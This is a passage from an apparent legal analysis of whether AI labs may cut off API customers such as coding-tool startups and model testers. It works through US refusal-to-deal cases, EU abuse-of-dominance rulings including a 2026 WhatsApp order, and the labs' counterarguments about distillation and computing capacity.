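In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had abandoned a voluntary and apparently profitable arrangement, and the evidence suggested that it was giving up immediate income to weaken its rival.

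In *Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rival telephone companies poor access to its network. Verizon shared the network only because a telecommunications law required it to. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It also declined to decide whether companies must ever share an essential facility, something rivals can't do business without.

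Suppose a lab stops selling to a startup whose coding tool competes with its own, while other labs still supply similar models. The startup can show a history of voluntary dealing, as in *Aspen Skiing*. It would have much more trouble showing that the lab has a monopoly, because the other labs' offers are evidence that it doesn't. It would also struggle to show that the lab gave up income, because a lab that is short of computing power can sell the same capacity to someone else the next day.

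A tester has a slightly better argument, because no other lab can sell it access to Claude. It could cite *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), in which independent repair firms sued Kodak for no longer selling them parts for its machines while competing with them for repairs. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial even though other companies sold competing machines. A tester's case would be most similar if OpenAI denied model access to rivals of Promptfoo, its own testing company. But Kodak's customers had already bought expensive equipment, whereas many API customers can switch models within weeks, so a court might well decide that they were not locked in to OpenAI in the same way.

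Courts have been unreceptive to similar claims about data. The analytics company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles until LinkedIn told it to stop. A district court rejected hiQ's claims that LinkedIn had unlawfully refused to deal and had denied it an essential facility. hiQ won a temporary order restoring its access on other grounds, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2022. Later that year, however, hiQ agreed to a judgment against it. hiQ also had a stronger basis for demanding access than a startup that relies on a private API, because anyone could view the pages it collected.

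Lemley and the law professor Matthew Wansley have proposed a rule more generous to startups. It would let a technology monopolist refuse to supply its direct competitors, but not companies that compete with it only in a downstream market. If Anthropic were a monopolist, for example, it could refuse to sell Claude to OpenAI but would have to supply a company like Windsurf or a maker of agent monitors. The proposal isn't current law, and a startup relying on it would first have to show that the lab was a monopolist.

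### Refusal to supply in the European Union

EU law is becoming more favourable to customers. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company had to share its infrastructure only under strict conditions, including that the infrastructure was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. A startup that could switch to another lab would fail that test.

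In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Android Auto* that a customer doesn't have to prove that a dominant company's infrastructure is indispensable if the company built it for others to use. The European Commission first applied that rule in June 2026, to Meta's WhatsApp, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026).

ChatGPT and other AI assistants used a Meta API that let businesses exchange messages with WhatsApp users. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants, giving existing ones until January 15. In March it replaced the ban with a fee of between €0.0490 and €0.1323 a message. An assistant that sent a million messages a month would have owed at least €49,000 a month. The European Commission treated the fee as equivalent to refusing access, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore the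 old terms, under which the assistants had paid nothing. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues.

The decision could matter to startups because a lab's API is infrastructure built for others to use. If a dominant lab cut off a customer, the customer might not have to prove that the model was indispensable. The Commission also held that a company that has voluntarily opened such a platform can't later argue that sharing it would weaken its incentive to invest. Because the Commission treated a fee as a refusal, a startup might also be able to challenge a price rise high enough to drive it out.

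All of this depends on the lab being dominant, and a lab whose rivals sell comparable models probably isn't. A tester could argue that access to each lab's model is a separate market, but the WhatsApp order doesn't decide that, and its findings are preliminary. Schrepel looked at 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites *Android Auto*, so a startup would be relying on a very new rule.

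Legal action can also be too slow. The Commission's order came almost eight months after Meta announced its ban. By then, a wrapper that needed 30 days to migrate would already have moved, and a tester with no substitute might have gone out of business.

The EU's Data Act would do little for a startup that wants to keep its provider, even if the Act's rules on switching between cloud services cover model APIs. Those rules help customers who want to switch. As Constantin pointed out when OpenAI announced its plan to end Cursor's contract, they don't protect customers whom the provider wants to drop.

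No competition authority appears to have opened an inquiry in 2026 into how labs choose or drop their API customers. The US inquiries that Bologa describes concern the chip designer Arm and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The WhatsApp case comes closest, but it protects AI companies that want to reach WhatsApp's users. It would not help a startup that needs a lab's model.

### The labs' case for choosing their customers

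Labs would object to any general duty to supply, and some of their reasons are strong. Distillation, for example, is a real threat. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A lab that had to keep serving a suspected distiller until it proved its case could lose much of what it was trying to protect.

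If courts accept Henderson and Lemley's argument and won't enforce the ban on training competing models, a lab's main remaining defence is to refuse access. Striking down the ban might therefore lead to more cutoffs, as labs refuse access to customers they can no longer sue.

A duty to supply would also require someone to set the price and the quantity. The Commission ordered free access to WhatsApp but, Schrepel notes, did not decide what fee Meta could lawfully charge. Free access would make no sense for a model, because every answer uses computing power that the lab could sell to someone else. When capacity is short, a regulator that guaranteed one startup's supply would take it from another customer.

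The rule could also make labs more cautious about giving access. A lab that can't easily withdraw access may hesitate to offer a new model widely, or may sell only to companies it already trusts. This would probably hurt small and unfamiliar startups most.

These arguments are much stronger for refusing a distiller or a rival lab than for dropping a paying customer overnight because its product competes with the lab's own. A narrower duty would address the second case by letting the lab choose its customers but requiring it, except in emergencies, to give reasons and at least 30 days' notice. The startup in the example would avoid its $240,000 loss, and the lab would be paid for everything it supplied during the notice period. A tester would gain less, because after 30 days it would still lose access to the model its clients want tested.
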